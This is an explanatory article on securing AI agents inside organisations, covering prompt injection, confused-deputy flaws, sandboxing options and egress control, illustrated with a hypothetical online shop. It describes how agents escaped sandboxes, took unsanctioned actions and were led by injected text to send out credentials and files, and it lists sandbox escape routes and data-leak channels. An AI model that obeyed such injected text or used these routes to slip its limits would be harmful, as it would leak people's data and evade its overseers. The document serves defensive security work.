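# Securing AI systems inside organisations: isolation, access control, provider checks and data handling

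## What organisations deploy and what can go wrong

Securing AI systems inside organisations is a branch of computer security that deals with the limits a company or public body places on AI software that can reach its files, accounts and networks. Early office uses of AI mostly produced text, and a person decided what to do with it. Many organisations now run agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them take actions as well. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as searching a database, running a command or sending an email. According to 2025 figures cited in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 88% of organisations use AI in at least one business function and 62% are experimenting with agents.

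An agent can do harm because it makes a mistake, someone manipulates it, or staff configure it badly. How much harm it can do depends largely on what it can reach, and therefore on how the organisation built the system.

### The parts of a deployment

The model takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software called the harness passes it instructions, context and tool results, and carries out its requests. Code runs in an execution environment, which may be a laptop, a server or a container (an isolated part of a server). The agent uses credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) to open the data sources it reads. Many agents connect to outside tools and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The provider is the company that runs the model or the agent platform.

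A hypothetical online shop has 40,000 customers and an AI support agent. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their records, runs short Python scripts to calculate refunds and sends replies. The shop runs the harness on its own server and pays a provider for access to a model.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that most agent software runs. Suppose a customer emails a shop to say that two of the five glasses in an order arrived broken. The harness combines the email with the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the tools and any stored notes. It sends this text to the model, which returns a structured request to look up the order. The request has no effect on the shop's systems until the harness parses it and calls the customer database with a credential that the shop gave it. The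 harness then adds the record to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. The model returns a few lines of Python to calculate two fifths of the price, less a discount, and the harness runs them on the server and adds the result to the text. Finally, the model returns a reply to the customer and a request to send it. The mail tool sends the reply and the loop ends.

The customer's email and the shop's own instructions end up in the same text. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all of them mix trusted and untrusted material in this way. This text, including the customer record, also goes to the provider on every turn. But the model never accesses the database or the mail server directly, and each action passes through software that can block it.

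### Who controls which part

Three arrangements are common. In the first, a chat service, staff type questions into the provider's website or app and the provider runs everything behind it. Such services can also run code. When Claude runs code in claude.ai, it uses a container on the provider's servers that lasts for one session, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. In the second arrangement, the provider hosts an agent, and the organisation connects it to company accounts and data. In the third, which the shop uses, the organisation runs the agent on its own machines and only the model is remote.

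| | Chat service | Agent on the provider's platform | Agent on the organisation's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Harness | Provider | Provider | Organisation |
| Where code runs | Provider's servers | Mostly the provider's servers | Organisation's servers or laptops |
| Credentials for company systems | Usually none, unless staff add connections | Organisation grants them; the platform may store them | Organisation |
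| Data the provider receives | What staff type, upload or connect | What the agent reads | What the harness puts into the text |

A real deployment can fit more than one of these columns. For example, a provider's agent may work through a connector inside the company network. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, notes that the customer remains responsible for the connector even when a remote agent starts the request. Under every arrangement, the organisation decides which data the agent may read and what authority it has. The third arrangement gives the shop the most control, but also the most opportunities to make mistakes. A harness does not by itself isolate anything from the rest of the server.

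### Why existing rules fit badly

Organisations already have ways of managing staff and software. OpenAI uses the handling of an invoice to compare both with agents. An employee checks the invoice against the purchase order and pays or escalates it. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related letters, then chooses among its tools. If a document-signing subscription needed for this work is about to lapse, the employee recognises that renewal means a new contract and asks someone, while the conventional software stops. The agent may infer that renewal supports the task and attempt the payment. The vendor and amount may both be within its limits, even though nobody authorised it to make the legal commitment of signing a contract.

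Something similar could happen at the shop. A customer writes that the courier left a parcel with a neighbour, also a customer, and asks for the neighbour's phone number. A support worker would probably hesitate to share it, and a refund form has no field for such a request. But the agent has a tool that finds phone numbers and an instruction to resolve complaints, so it could send the number within seconds.

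The comparison slightly overstates employees' judgement, since people also fall for plausible requests. But it does identify a difficult combination, because an agent improvises like a person at the speed of software, and a valid login doesn't show whether the task required the database lookup.

### Prompt injection

The neighbour's phone number leaks through an honest request, but an attacker can also cause leaks deliberately through prompt injection, which is text, often hidden in a document or message, that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. For example, an email to the shop might contain white text on a white background that tells the agent to look up the last ten orders and include the names and addresses in its reply. This is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants the text where the agent will find it. In direct prompt injection, the person using the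 system enters the instructions.

Security staff often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can fully prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which separate commands from data so that the database never interprets the customer's input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of one, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as data. Training and labelling can make attacks harder but, on this account, may never stop them altogether.

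The best public measurement comes from a contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to trigger a specified harmful action and leave no trace of it in the agent's final answer. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed at least sometimes, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models are no longer the newest. Unlike a stranger emailing the shop, the contestants could read the conversation where their text would be inserted and knew the exact action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in real use. However, an attacker can send as many attempts as they like to a public inbox. On a different test of a later model, Claude Opus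 4.7, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when they could adapt over 100 attempts.

Attacks of this kind still affect widely used products. On 5 December, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* on three related methods for stealing data through Microsoft's assistant without the victim clicking anything. The text can also come from a company rather than a criminal. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the cloud company will stop sending agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions, which it had used as an anti-abuse measure.

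### The confused deputy

An injected instruction is useful to an attacker only if the agent can do something the attacker cannot. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program with high privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the place for debugging output. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the debugging output replaced the billing data.

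Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from both the user and the company, and had no way to specify which it was using for which file. The support agent has the same problem. A customer is allowed to see one record, but the agent uses the shop's credential, which opens 40,000, and the database checks that credential. Hardy could fix the compiler by changing how programs receive authority, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because the mix-up happens inside the model, where redesigning permissions can't prevent it. The shop can still limit the access that the agent could misuse.

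Researchers have found this fault in working systems. In *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede describes spending a month attacking two agents, which a company's staff used through the messaging service Slack, to find weaknesses. The agents acted with the broad permissions of service accounts (logins that belong to software) rather than those of the employee making the request. In threads with several participants, one person could obtain the others' Gmail and Zoom data. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports a test closer to the shop's case. The security company Zenity built a copy of a customer-service agent, connected it to a test customer database, and extracted complete records by attacking it.

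The principle of least privilege applies here. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as quoted in *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*. David C passes on a version for language models, under which a model's privileges should drop to a party's level when it processes that party's text. While the support agent handles an email from one customer, it should be able to see only what that customer could see.

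### Failure without an attacker

Many incidents involve no attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file collected the variables of the whole computer and exposed live passwords. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, describes agents that put more than 13,000 images, some showing customer records, into public code repositories. *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* (Axios, 2026) notes that many of the unauthorised actions in AI labs' security tests came from agents behaving in unintended ways.

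Better models do not simply remove this risk. Anthropic observes that less capable models misread situations and make obvious errors, while more capable ones make fewer errors but find more unexpected routes to a goal. Its own models have escaped a sandbox, an environment meant to confine them, to finish a task. The goal itself may be innocent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from ASD's ACSC in Australia and agencies in the United States and other allied countries, describes an agent that switches off security updates because its task is to keep a system running. At the shop, the agent could confuse two customers with the same name and send one woman's address to the other.

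### Measuring what an agent could do

OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing deployments. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The blast radius is the harm still possible after the enforced controls are applied. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

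Suppose the shop has set up its agent in the quickest way. The database credential lets it read every record, the mail tool lets it send to any address, and Python runs on a server with an ordinary internet connection. The reachable surface then includes the inbox, all 40,000 records, any files and credentials on that server, and any address on the internet. With no enforced limits, the blast radius is as wide as the surface allows and includes disclosure of the customer list, fraudulent emails in the shop's name, and damage to the server. The maximum completed effect is probably disclosure of the whole customer list to a stranger, because no step needs anyone's approval. The agent has no payment tool, so it can promise a wrong refund in writing but can't pay it, though the shop may feel bound to honour the promise.

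Requiring a member of staff to approve each reply helps against fraudulent emails, because sending one then takes a second decision. The customer list remains exposed, since a Python script could send it to a website without producing a reply to approve. OpenAI makes the same point about an agent that drafts answers to customers, noting that approving what the agent sends does not undo what it has read or block other ways for data to leave. If the database instead returned only the record of the customer who had written, one malicious email could expose only one customer's data through the database. The files on the server would still need protection.

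Anthropic splits risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It reports that training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while wider access increases the potential damage. Overall risk can therefore rise even as models become safer. If the shop switched to a model that was ten times harder to manipulate, and therefore gave it access to 40,000 records instead of one, the expected number of leaked records per attack could rise 4,000-fold.

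### Enforced controls and model-based checks

The shop could try to protect its records by telling the model in the system prompt never to reveal one customer's data to another. This is a model-based check, a safeguard that depends on a model's judgement. Having a second model review the first one's replies is also a model-based check. The shop could instead have the database return only the sender's record. This is an enforced control, a limit applied by software outside the model, which holds whatever the model outputs. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes probabilistic from deterministic controls in much the same way.

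Model-based checks are worth having. Anthropic's automatic reviewer for its coding agent stops roughly 83% of overeager actions before they happen, but the rest go through, and an attacker can keep looking for actions it misses. Written instructions are weaker. Pirch and colleagues note that only the model enforces them, so later text can override them. They propose that the system check every request from the model, as an operating system does with a user, because the model may be deceived at any time. A check can also block actions it should allow. Simon Willison describes a case in which the reviewer let a malicious process start and then blocked the command meant to stop it.

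Enforced controls limit the worst an agent can do, while model-based checks affect only how often it gets near that limit. The clearest evidence comes from a test at Anthropic in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a ready-made prompt, and the employee ran it. Among the setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences check for departures from what the user wants, and there was none to detect because the user had supplied the instruction. Blocking the outgoing request, or using a file system that kept the credentials out of reach, would have prevented the leak in every run.

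An enforced limit is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. Pirch and colleagues found that several protections in the four agents they studied failed against attackers of modest ability, and that operating the agents safely required detailed knowledge and careful configuration. Enforced controls also cannot check most of what an agent writes. If the support agent sends the right customer a refund figure that is wrong by a factor of ten, it has broken no access rule, so a person or another model has to check the content to catch the error.

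## Isolating the environment where code runs

When the support agent's refund scripts run directly on the shop's server, they can reach its files and the internet. A sandbox removes most of that access, whether a script results from a mistake or an attacker's email.

### From the model's output to the operating system

When the model returns the Python for the two broken glasses, the harness has the operating system start the Python interpreter as a new process (a running program). Unless the shop arranges otherwise, this process runs under the same user account as the harness, so it has the same access to the file that holds the database password.

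The multiplication runs directly on the processor and affects nothing else. To open a file, contact another computer or start a second program, the process has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the whole machine. It carries out the request if the user account has permission. A script that reads the password file makes the same kind of call as one that reads a price list, and the kernel permits both.

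Having the harness inspect each script before running it is not enough, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026). The harness can check the command it starts but not the programs that command then starts, and attackers often reach a forbidden program through an approved one. A sandbox enforced by the operating system also covers the programs that the command starts.

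### Process sandboxes and containers

A process sandbox runs a program on the ordinary operating system but makes the kernel refuse more of its requests. macOS has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt. On Linux, Bubblewrap starts a program with a reduced view of the file system, and seccomp filters the system calls that a process may make. If the refund script tries to open the password file, it gets an error.

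The script still shares a kernel with the rest of the server. If a permitted system call can trigger a bug in that kernel, the script may be able to take over the machine. Stricter filters expose fewer bugs, but they are hard to write. According to the documentation of gVisor, a stronger sandbox from Google, a filter has to match the exact calls one program needs, and a filter loose enough for most programs exposes most of the kernel.

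Process sandboxes add very little overhead. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, built one from standard Linux features. It added about 5 milliseconds to start-up, compared with the 30 or so they list for Bubblewrap, and did not measurably slow a database. Sandlock behaved as intended in all ten checks on file, network and resource rules. But they did not test it against kernel bugs, and recommend a virtual machine for hostile code from several customers on one computer.

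A container packages a program with its own files and libraries. Linux namespaces limit the program's view of the machine to its own file system, processes and network connections, while control groups, or cgroups, cap the memory and processor time it can use. In a container run with Docker, the most familiar container tool, the refund script would not see the harness or its files, but its system calls would still go to the server's kernel.

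Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, examine seven container escapes from 2022 to 2024. One of them, Dirty Pipe, used a kernel bug that let an ordinary user overwrite data the kernel held as read-only. In another, Leaky Vessels, a flaw in the program that starts containers gave access to the host's file system. Moore and Zenla argue that giving each container its own kernel would have stopped all seven, though they work for Edera, which makes such a system. Careless settings can also undo the isolation without any bug, for example by making the server's home directories visible inside the container. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates the isolation strength of containers as depending on their setup.

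### gVisor and virtual machines

gVisor places a second kernel between the program and the host. This component, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary process and handles the script's system calls itself. When the script opens a file, the Sentry normally obtains it from a separate helper process. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, no system call passes straight through to the host, and the Sentry may make only a small set of host calls of its own. An attacker therefore usually has to break the Sentry and then get past a second layer of ordinary Linux restrictions, as gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* points out.

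gVisor's extra layer slows down system calls. According to Anthropic, pure computation runs at about full speed, simple system calls take about twice as long, and programs that open and close many files can run 10 to 200 times slower. A web-server test by Moore and Zenla took 220 milliseconds under gVisor and 15 under Docker.

A virtual machine gives the code its own complete kernel, the guest kernel, which handles the code's system calls and runs on virtual hardware. The hypervisor and its device emulators run on the host and supply the virtual processor, disk and network card. To escape, an attacker normally has to take control of the guest kernel and then find a bug in the hypervisor or an emulator. Device emulators can be complicated, so Anthropic cautions that virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor.

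A microVM leaves out most of the virtual devices found in a full virtual machine. Firecracker, the best-known software for running microVMs, boots one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory, by Anthropic's figures. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that gives every agent job its own Firecracker machine, chosen as the strongest isolation that still starts quickly enough. A full virtual machine keeps the devices an ordinary operating system expects, so it runs more software unchanged, but it takes longer to boot and leaves more device code for an attacker to probe.

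Published start-up times for Firecracker vary because researchers end their measurements at different points. In *Nanvix*, Segarra, Penna and colleagues (2026) measured the time from a request to a small web program's first reply. Firecracker took 1,055 milliseconds, gVisor 161 and an unprotected process 3. Restoring Firecracker from a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine that has already booted, cut its time to 69 milliseconds. Moore and Zenla also included the time to start a container inside the virtual machine and measured 2.4 seconds for Firecracker, compared with 0.57 for Docker and 0.68 for gVisor.

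Isolation can reduce convenience more than it reduces speed. *SideKernel* (2026) compares five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on Macs, using 23 tests of what users could do inside them. The two best, including SideKernel itself, passed 19 tests, and the other three passed 12.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly restricts a program before it makes any system call. It is a compact instruction format that a separate program, the runtime, executes. The runtime confines the code to one block of memory, and the code can affect the outside world only through functions that the runtime provides. WASI, a standard set of such functions, can give a program access to one folder and nothing else. A Python script needs an interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, and some Python packages will not work in it.

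A bug in the WebAssembly runtime could let code escape into the runtime's own process, with whatever access that process has. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) calls WebAssembly "bulletproof isolation", which is too strong for any software that can contain bugs. Segarra and colleagues, by contrast, describe two WebAssembly-based platforms as sacrificing security and compatibility for fast starts and dense packing. *Enabling Real-Time Programmability for RAN Functions* (2026) reports that, compared with running directly, a telecommunications program used 29% more processor time and 3.3 times the memory in WebAssembly, and 65% more processor time and 2.9 times the memory in a container.

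The times in this table come from different machines and tests, so they show rough scale only.

| Sandbox | Where it intervenes | Shared with the host | What an escape requires | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Seatbelt, Bubblewrap, seccomp) | The kernel refuses more requests | Kernel | A kernel bug or a gap in the rules | About 5 to 30 ms at start-up (Wang and Zheng) |
| Container (Docker) | The kernel gives the program a private view | Kernel | A kernel bug, a fault in the container software or unsafe settings | 0.57 s at start-up (Moore and Zenla) |
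| gVisor | The Sentry handles system calls | Kernel, through a small set of calls | A bug in the Sentry, then a way past the Linux restrictions | 0.68 s at start-up (Moore and Zenla); some file work 10 to 200 times slower (Anthropic) |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | A guest kernel handles system calls | Hypervisor and a few device emulators | Usually control of the guest kernel, then a bug in the host software | 1.06 s at start-up, or 0.07 s from a snapshot (Segarra and colleagues) |
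| Full virtual machine | A guest kernel handles system calls | Hypervisor and more device emulators | As for a microVM, with more device code to attack | A full operating-system boot; high overhead (Anthropic) |
| WebAssembly | The runtime limits the code before any system call | Runtime process and kernel | A bug in the runtime | 29% more processor time, 3.3 times the memory (one telecoms program) |

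All six also share the physical processor with whatever else runs on the machine. None reliably prevents side-channel attacks, in which code infers secrets from traces such as timing. Protection depends mainly on updates to the host and its hardware.

### File rules

Even with a strong sandbox, an organisation has to decide which files to put inside it. It usually gives the agent a workspace, a folder where the agent can read and write freely, and blocks writes everywhere else.

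Some files outside the workspace are dangerous to leave writable because the computer runs them automatically. On many developers' machines, a file named .zshrc runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. If an agent adds a line to it, that line later runs outside the sandbox with all of the developer's access. NVIDIA gives other examples, such as a fake copy of Python in a folder where the system looks for programs, or an address in a settings file changed to send data to an attacker.

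Files inside the workspace can also give an agent a way out of the sandbox. Coding agents read project settings that may define hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at certain moments, and commands that start MCP servers. Both often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit these settings can run its own commands there. NVIDIA therefore wants the agent's configuration files, wherever they are, to be changeable only by a person editing them by hand.

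A read-only hook is still dangerous if an attacker wrote it. Anthropic received reports that Claude Code, its coding agent, read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a hook in a downloaded project could run before the user answered. Claude Code now reads those settings only after the user agrees to trust the folder.

Where the software enforces the rules also matters. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, the file checks ran with the same privileges as the code that handled untrusted input, so an attacker who took over that code could probably bypass the checks too. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but its file-editing tools, hooks and MCP servers run directly on the host. Anthropic also offers a separate sandbox runtime that encloses the whole program and blocks writes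 to several hook and configuration files by default. On macOS the runtime checks each write as it happens, but on Linux it relies on a list of protected files made at launch, which does not cover a project that the agent creates later in the session.

Limiting what an agent can read protects secrets. A read-only folder stops an agent from changing code, but the agent can still read any passwords, cloud keys and access tokens stored there. Anthropic suggests copying in only the files the task needs. A link inside the workspace can point to a file outside it, so the software must follow the link before it checks the location. Where staff want to review an agent's changes, an overlay file system stores them in a separate layer, which staff can inspect and then apply or discard.

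### Disposable environments and resource limits

A sandbox that stays in use collects downloaded packages, cached credentials and data from earlier jobs. At the shop, a script influenced by a malicious email could leave behind an altered file that affects the next customer's refund. NVIDIA recommends either creating a new sandbox for each task or command and destroying it afterwards, or rebuilding a longer-lived one on a schedule, such as weekly for virtual machines. Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK* describes the first approach, with a new container for each user task. The container can keep temporary files in memory so that they disappear when it stops.

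Loading packages may delay a new sandbox more than booting does. *Readie* (2026) reports that fresh sandboxes took 2.74 to 7.28 seconds to load the Python packages that agents' code required, and that more than half of this time was spent compiling them. Starting from a snapshot taken after the packages have loaded avoids most of the wait. A snapshot shared between customers must not contain any customer's code or data. Segarra and colleagues add that each restored machine must reset its source of random numbers, or two copies could generate the same secret key.

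A faulty script can also bring down a server without touching a file, by filling the memory or endlessly starting copies of itself. Anthropic's example of a hardened container allows 2 GB of memory, two processors and 100 processes. *AgentCgroup* (2026) explains that cgroups can enforce a soft memory limit, at which the kernel slows the program and tries to reclaim memory, and a hard limit, at which it kills a process.

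Agents make resource limits difficult to choose, because a compiler may need gigabytes of memory while reading a file needs almost none. *TideSand* (2026) found that processor use came in short bursts but memory stayed occupied between them, so a server full of waiting agents may run out of memory while its processors sit idle. gVisor relies on the host's cgroups to limit resources. Sandlock enforces its own limits, but Wang and Zheng consider cgroups stronger against deliberate attacks. The harness should also set a time limit, because a script that waits forever can use too few resources to reach the other limits.

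### Anthropic's choices for three products

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it uses isolation in three products, and why. Its chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a temporary container that uses gVisor. None of this code runs on the customer's computer, so Anthropic was mainly concerned with protecting its own systems and keeping customers separate from each other, a familiar concern for cloud companies.

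Claude Code runs on a developer's machine and needs the developer's files. Anthropic chose to sandbox it with Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux, which start quickly and let it work on the files in place. The sandbox allows reads, restricts writes to the workspace and denies network access by default. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that file and network limits depend on each other, because an agent with open network access can send out any secret it reads, while an agent with unrestricted file access can alter the system to regain network access. A process outside the sandbox still decides whether each command runs inside it, so a misled user can approve running a command outside the sandbox. Anthropic accepted this risk partly because developers can usually read the commands they approve.

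Anthropic gave Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, a full virtual machine, using the virtualisation systems built into macOS and Windows. The machine can access the folder the user selects and Cowork's own settings folder, while the user's credentials stay outside it. A folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete.

The stronger boundary caused practical problems. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and left code execution inside, a change it says had minimal effect on security. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some have to work with programs on the host. Administrators therefore have to judge these servers like any other installed software. Companies' security-monitoring programs also could not monitor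 activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this does not replace live monitoring.

The three choices fit each product's users and where it runs, so not every product has Anthropic's strongest sandbox. Anthropic found that established components, including gVisor and the hypervisors, held up, while faults appeared in the software it had written around them. This is a good reason for a small organisation to use a standard sandbox with few additions.

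### NVIDIA's mandatory and recommended controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, wrote its January 2026 guidance mainly for coding agents. The guidance lists three controls as mandatory: blocking network connections except to known-good destinations, blocking writes outside the workspace, and blocking all writes to agent configuration files. NVIDIA says these controls together stop the simple attacks it has seen in practice.

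Its recommended controls deal with the risks that remain:

- Block reads outside the workspace.
- Put the whole development environment in the sandbox, including hooks, MCP start-up scripts and file tools.
- Use virtualisation to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's.
- Require a person's approval each time an action would break the isolation rules, and never reuse an earlier approval.
- Supply only the secrets that the current task needs, preferably in a way that keeps them from the agent.
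- Destroy or rebuild the sandbox regularly.

NVIDIA ranks a separate kernel, the main reason to use a virtual machine, below two rules about writing files. This order makes sense on a developer's laptop, where an attacker who can edit a start-up file doesn't need a kernel bug. But agents run arbitrary code by design, which lets an attacker try kernel bugs directly, and NVIDIA notes that virtualisation often adds only a modest delay compared with the time spent waiting for the model. NVIDIA's guidance also restricts reading files outside the workspace more than Claude Code's sandbox does.

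NVIDIA suggests that organisations apply the rules in tiers. Company-wide bans on access to sensitive files come first, and no user can override them. The agent may then work freely in its workspace, except on configuration files, and take a few specifically permitted actions outside it. Everything else requires case-by-case approval.

### Harm inside the sandbox

Even inside a sandbox, an agent can misuse the access it was given. If the workspace contains the only copy of a company's accounts, the agent can ruin them. It can also leak data through a permitted connection. Isolating the code also does not change what the harness sends to the provider.

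*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) distinguishes authority failures, in which the isolation works as designed but allows more than the task requires, from containment failures, in which the agent defeats the isolation. Its example of an authority failure is a cybersecurity exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Containment failures also occurred in 2026, when models being evaluated by AI laboratories escaped their test environments and reached outside systems.

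The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A stronger sandbox makes containment failures less likely, but it would not have prevented the institute's 19 actions, because the agents already had the access they used. Preventing those actions would have required narrower access or a check on each one.

### A sandbox for the refund scripts

The shop's scripts take a price, a quantity and a discount, and return a number. They need no network connection, no customer files and no packages beyond standard Python. But an attacker can influence them by sending an email, and they currently run in the same environment as the harness and its database password.

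A process sandbox would be the fastest option, but a kernel bug could expose the whole server. A microVM would give the scripts their own kernel, but the shop rents its server from a cloud company, so the server is a virtual machine, and many virtual machines cannot run another one inside them. WebAssembly would suit simple arithmetic, though the shop would have to maintain a special version of Python.

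gVisor is the best fit. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, documentation for a tool that runs agents on container systems, recommends it where strong isolation has to work without hardware virtualisation. Its main weakness is slow file handling, which hardly matters to a script that only does sums. If each script took 0.68 seconds to start, as in Moore and Zenla's test, 500 scripts a day would add less than six minutes of waiting in total.

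The harness should start a new gVisor container for each script and destroy it afterwards. The container has no network connection, runs under an account without administrator rights and has a read-only file system, except for a small temporary folder in memory. It contains Python but none of the shop's files or passwords. The harness passes in the figures for one order and accepts only a number back. Limits of 256 MB of memory, one processor, 20 processes and ten seconds should be more than enough, and the shop can adjust them after testing.

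With this arrangement, a malicious script would have to escape from gVisor before it could read the server's password file or send the customer list to a website. It could still return the wrong refund. The sandbox does not change the database and mail tools, because the harness calls them from outside the container.

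## Limiting network traffic and protecting credentials

The refund scripts now run without a network connection, but the harness needs one to reach the model, the mail service and the customer database. Its server can still connect to any address on the internet, and the database password is stored in a file on that server. Egress control restricts which outside destinations a system may send traffic to. A credential broker keeps passwords and keys where the agent cannot read them. One piece of software often does both, because it is convenient to add passwords to traffic as it leaves.

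### Default-deny egress

Under a default-deny rule, every connection fails unless its destination is on a list, the allowlist. Organisations usually enforce the rule with a proxy, a program that forwards other programs' requests. It runs outside the sandbox, so code inside cannot change its settings. In the arrangement that Anthropic recommends, a request goes through four steps:

1. A program in the sandbox tries to contact a website. The sandbox has no route to the internet, so the program can only pass its request to the proxy.
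2. The proxy looks for the site's name on the allowlist and refuses the request if the name is missing.
3. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up the numerical address that belongs to it.
4. The proxy forwards the request. It logs refused requests as well as forwarded ones.

Domain name lookups also need limits, because a program can put stolen data in the name it looks up. The lookup may then carry that data to whoever runs the domain, even if the program never connects to it. NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through designated, trusted servers. The proxy arrangement is stricter because code in the sandbox cannot look up names at all, and the proxy looks up a name only after approving it.

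An approved domain name can also point to an unexpected address. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's proxy refuses a name that points only to local addresses. These include the metadata address, where programs on a cloud server can often collect that server's credentials.

Programs normally find the proxy through a setting, which they can ignore, so the sandbox must have no other route out. In Claude Code's sandbox, most database drivers ignore the setting and so cannot connect even to a permitted host. An organisation can redirect such traffic to the proxy at the network level, but this requires more configuration.

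Pluto Security tested these defences in April 2026 on Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents in its cloud. When the testers removed the proxy settings, name lookups failed and a firewall dropped direct connections. The proxy also rejected a login token copied from another container. However, the service allowed unrestricted internet access by default, so the testers had to switch on the restrictions first. They put one host on the allowlist and found that Anthropic had added six more, including an error-reporting service and a test version of its API. A customer listing its permitted destinations for an auditor would have missed all six.

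Organisations also have to decide what happens when an agent needs to reach a destination that is not on the list. Claude Code can block the request, prompt the user, or allow the host for a single command. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running agents in a sandbox, prompts an operator and keeps approved destinations open until someone rebuilds the sandbox. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* warns against approving broad domains where anyone can host files, because the agent can then fetch anything stored there.

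The list may also not cover all network traffic. In Claude Code, it does not apply to the built-in tool that fetches web pages unless the organisation puts the whole program behind the proxy.

### Leaks through permitted destinations

An allowlist would have stopped the leak of cloud credentials in Anthropic's phishing test, described earlier, but an allowlist did not prevent another leak that Anthropic described in May 2026.

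Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's API, so the API was on its allowlist. An outside party showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could exploit this. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, reading other files in the folder and uploading them through the API with the attacker's key. The proxy checked only the destination, which was permitted, so the files reached the attacker's account even though the virtual machine around the agent worked as designed.

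Anthropic concluded that putting a domain on an allowlist gives the agent access to every function available there. It now uses a proxy inside the agent's virtual machine that accepts API requests only if they carry the session token issued to that machine. The proxy had to be inside the machine because Anthropic's servers could not distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

An organisation can add several checks beyond the destination:

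| Check | What it adds | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Only Git can reach GitHub, for example | Staff must maintain the list, and the permitted program can still carry data out |
| Account | Requests must use the organisation's own credential, which blocks uploads to an attacker's account | The proxy needs to recognise each service's credentials |
| Method and path | The agent can read from a service but not write or delete | Each service needs its own rules, and even a read request can carry data in its address |
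| Content | The proxy can block requests that contain known secrets | Encoded or reworded data can get past, and harmless requests may fail |

Content checks can miss encoded credentials. In the phishing test, the prompt told Claude to encode the credentials before sending them, so a filter that searched for the original text would have found nothing.

A proxy can check the account, path, method or content of a request only if it can read the request, and most web traffic is encrypted. A proxy that does not decrypt traffic has to rely on the host name the program supplies, and some techniques let a program name a permitted host while reaching another. The proxy can instead decrypt each request, check it and encrypt it again. Programs in the sandbox then have to trust the proxy's certificate, which someone must install and maintain. Every password and document sent through the proxy can also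 be read there.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw does not decrypt traffic to npm, a widely used source of JavaScript packages, because decryption causes a compatibility problem. For that traffic, it checks the host, the port and the program, but not the request itself.

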